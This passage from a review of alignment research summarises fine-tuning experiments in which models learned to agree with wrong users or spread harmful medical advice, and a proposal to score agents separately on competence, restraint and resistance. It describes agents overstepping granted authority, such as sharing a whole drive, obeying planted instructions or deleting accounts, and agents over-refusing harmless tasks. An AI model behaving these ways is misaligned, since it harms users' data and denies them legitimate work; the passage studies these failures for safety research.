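Developers also need to protect safety when they train a model for something else, as Niu and colleagues' helpfulness-only version of Llama showed. *Selective Generalization*, a 2025 project by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways of teaching a model new skills without making it less aligned in general. This reverses the usual constraint, so that alignment is what must be preserved.

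In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma-2b-it to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training data, users asked whether their answer was right, and it always was. The model got better at mathematics but also learned to agree with users who were wrong, even about medicine and capital cities. In another experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects. Treating harmful advice as the intended skill gave them a clear test of whether the effects of training on one subject could be confined to that subject.

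Each experiment used a small set of examples of good behavior. In the medical experiment, adding about 300 of these examples to the training data didn't prevent the damage, and giving them more weight improved alignment but weakened the new skill. A KL penalty measured only on those examples worked better, as did DPO. In the mathematics experiment, gradient projection gave the best balance. This is the same operation as in OGPSA, with the roles of safety and capability swapped. The mathematics results varied widely over six runs, so the ranking of the methods in that experiment is uncertain.

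No method eliminated the trade-off, and the examples mainly protected the subjects they resembled. Corrections about capital cities didn't stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors. Only examples about common divisors helped with that. So a developer who wants to keep alignment fixed faces the same difficulty as one who wants to keep capabilities fixed, because both must choose what to protect and neither can list everything that matters. Azarbal and colleagues also knew in advance how their data might mislead the model, and hidden flaws in real training data would be harder to guard against.

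### Separate scores for agents

All these methods assume a developer can measure safety and usefulness separately. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that the usual tests for agents don't separate the two, because they record only whether an agent refused a malicious request and complied with a harmless one. The paper proposes three yes-or-no scores for each action. Competence means the action does what the user intended, restraint means it uses only the authority the user granted, and resistance means it doesn't obey a malicious request or an instruction planted in a document or web page.

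Suppose a user asks an agent to share a budget folder with a colleague named Ana.

| What the agent does | Competence | Restraint | Resistance | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Shares the user's whole drive | Yes | No | Yes | Pass |
| Refuses | No | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| Shares the folder, and obeys a hidden instruction to send it to a stranger | Yes | No | No | Fail |

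The usual score is the same for the first two rows, although sharing the whole drive could expose private files. Li and Zhao cite research in which leading models with no special safety training used only the authority they needed on fewer than 15% of requests. In other work they cite, agents trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. In one set of attacks, the trained agent deleted a user's account 78% of the time.

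Li and Zhao conclude that safety training can't teach restraint, because the text an agent reads doesn't include what the user has authorised. They propose having a separate program check each action against the user's permissions before it runs. If that works, the model needs less safety training and keeps more of its capability. But somebody still has to write the permissions, which they acknowledge is difficult for open-ended tasks.

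They also call the alignment tax "an artifact, not a price", arguing that a single refusal score makes resistance and competence look like opposites. This goes too far, because failing at the first step of half of all harmless tasks is a real loss of competence that separate scores would show just as clearly. DirectRefusal also made a model worse at mathematics, and that loss doesn't depend on how refusals are scored.

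Even with separate scores, a developer must still choose between an agent that fails more tasks and one that oversteps its authority more often. Li and Zhao say that a method that raises one score by lowering another is not an improvement. Taken literally, this rule allows no drop in any of the three scores, so it would exclude an agent that fails one more task in a thousand but no longer shares whole drives. A developer who instead limited how often an agent may exceed its authority, and maximised competence within that limit, would accept that agent.
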